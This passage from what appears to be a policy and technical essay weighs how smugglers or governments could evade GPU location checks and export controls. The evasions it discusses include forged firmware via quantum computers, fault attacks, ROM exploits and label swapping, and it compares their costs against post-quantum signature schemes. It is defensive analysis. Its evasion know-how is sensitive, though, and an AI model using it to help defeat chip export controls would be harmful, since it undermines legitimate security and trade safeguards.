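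Location checks are also protected by the time a signal takes to travel, which does not depend on cryptography. Singapore and Shanghai are about 3,800 kilometres apart, so a signal through fibre takes at least 38 milliseconds to go there and back. No firmware can make a GPU in Shanghai answer a server in Singapore faster than that. To make the GPU appear to be in Singapore, its owner would have to copy its secret identity key to a machine there, and one such machine could answer for thousands of smuggled GPUs.

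Whether forged firmware could copy a GPU's identity key depends on the hardware. Gu and colleagues report that on Hopper only one security processor can access the identity key in the fuses. If even that processor's firmware can use the key but not read it, the attacker would have to compute each GPU's key separately on the CRQC, which could take minutes to days per chip, depending on the machine and the type of key. It would be quicker to forge NVIDIA's signature on certificates for new identity keys, but a verifier can reject these by keeping its own list of the genuine keys.

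The owner can also refuse the migration steps in the previous section, which require installing new firmware and letting the manufacturer burn fuses. A smuggler will do neither. A dormant LMS check that needs a fuse burned later is therefore useful to an honest data centre, but it gives almost no protection against an owner who wants to forge signatures. To protect against such an owner, the chip must be sold with the post-quantum check already on and the classical signature no longer sufficient alone. An expiring licence could force owners to update if the manufacturer renewed it only for chips with the new check turned on, but they would have to update before anyone could forge signatures.

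### Cheaper ways to cheat

An owner with physical access to the chip may never need a quantum computer, and many evasions don't involve the chip's cryptography. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a smuggling case in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another. A Chinese company can also rent chips in a data centre abroad, a practice that another of the three bills tries to restrict.

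The owner can also attack the hardware. A well-timed fault attack can make a processor skip a signature check, and a laboratory can open a chip to look for its secrets. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude sophisticated physical attacks from the threats that NVIDIA's confidential computing is meant to stop. Gu and colleagues also exclude them, but argue that modern GPUs are so densely packaged that opening one is difficult and likely to destroy it.

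Physical attacks usually open one chip at a time, so the cheaper method depends on how many chips the owner has. If the quantum computation costs $Q$ and a physical attack costs $f$ per chip, including the chips it destroys, forgery is cheaper for more than $Q/f$ chips. With guessed costs of $100 million for $Q$ and $5,000 for $f$, the break-even point is 20,000 chips. A smuggler with a few hundred chips would choose the physical attack, but a government with 100,000 would save $400 million by forging.

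A flaw in the ROM is a stronger objection, because a single exploit can also work on every chip of a model. In 2018 researchers published such a flaw in NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch. It let owners run their own code, and Nintendo could not repair the consoles it had already sold. The attack required a cable and a way to short two contacts, which made it harder than installing a forged update but far easier than obtaining a quantum computer. A manufacturer worried about hostile owners should therefore put at least as much effort into testing its ROM as into choosing the signature algorithm.

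Old chips also become less useful. If performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years, a new chip does sixteen times the work of a ten-year-old chip that sold for the same price. A country that has a CRQC in 2035 may therefore care little about freeing chips from 2028. This weakens the case for protecting the oldest chips more than the case for protecting chips sold in 2032, which would be only three years old and might have the same ROM as the 2028 chips.

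For export controls over the next five years, audits and ordinary hardware security probably matter more than post-quantum signatures. The signatures are still worth including in new designs because they take up so little silicon and nobody can add them to the ROM later. The June text of the Chip Security Act offers a way to compare the two. It would require yearly reports, starting two years after enactment, that include an estimate of the cost of defeating the security mechanisms "at-scale". That estimate should cover forged firmware as well as physical attacks and flaws in the ROM.

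### When the manufacturer can no longer sign

Manufacturers that choose LMS or XMSS for AI chips risk losing the ability to sign firmware. If that happens, they cannot fix a bug in the location check, and every owner can exploit it until the chip is retired.

Under a licensing scheme, losing the key that signs the permissions would be worse for honest owners, because their chips would slow down or stop once the current permissions ran out. The manufacturer could prepare by signing an emergency firmware image that needs no permission and keeping it offline. But anyone who stole that image could remove the licensing limits from every chip that accepts it, without forging a signature. Keeping backup signing keys in separate HSMs is a safer precaution.

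Ordinary firmware releases are unlikely to use up a large tree. A manufacturer that made 40 driver releases a year and signed ten firmware images for each would use 400 signatures a year. At that rate, a tree of height 10 would run out of signatures after about two and a half years, while one of height 15 would last about 82 years.

Individual licences need far more signatures than firmware does. A million chips with monthly licences need about 33,000 signatures a day, so a hash-based key with a tree of height 15 would last about one day. ML-DSA has no practical limit on signatures, so it suits this job better. A manufacturer that prefers hash-based signatures could instead put all the month's licences in a hash tree and sign only its root, once a month. Each chip would receive its own licence and about 20 hashes that connect it to the root. In either case, the licences should have their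 own key, so that the licensing server cannot use up the firmware key's signatures.

Reusing a one-time key would also be unusually dangerous here because the chips' owners have the hardware to exploit the reuse. With the LMS settings from the earlier sections, the search that takes one good GPU about four hours would take a thousand GPUs about 15 seconds.
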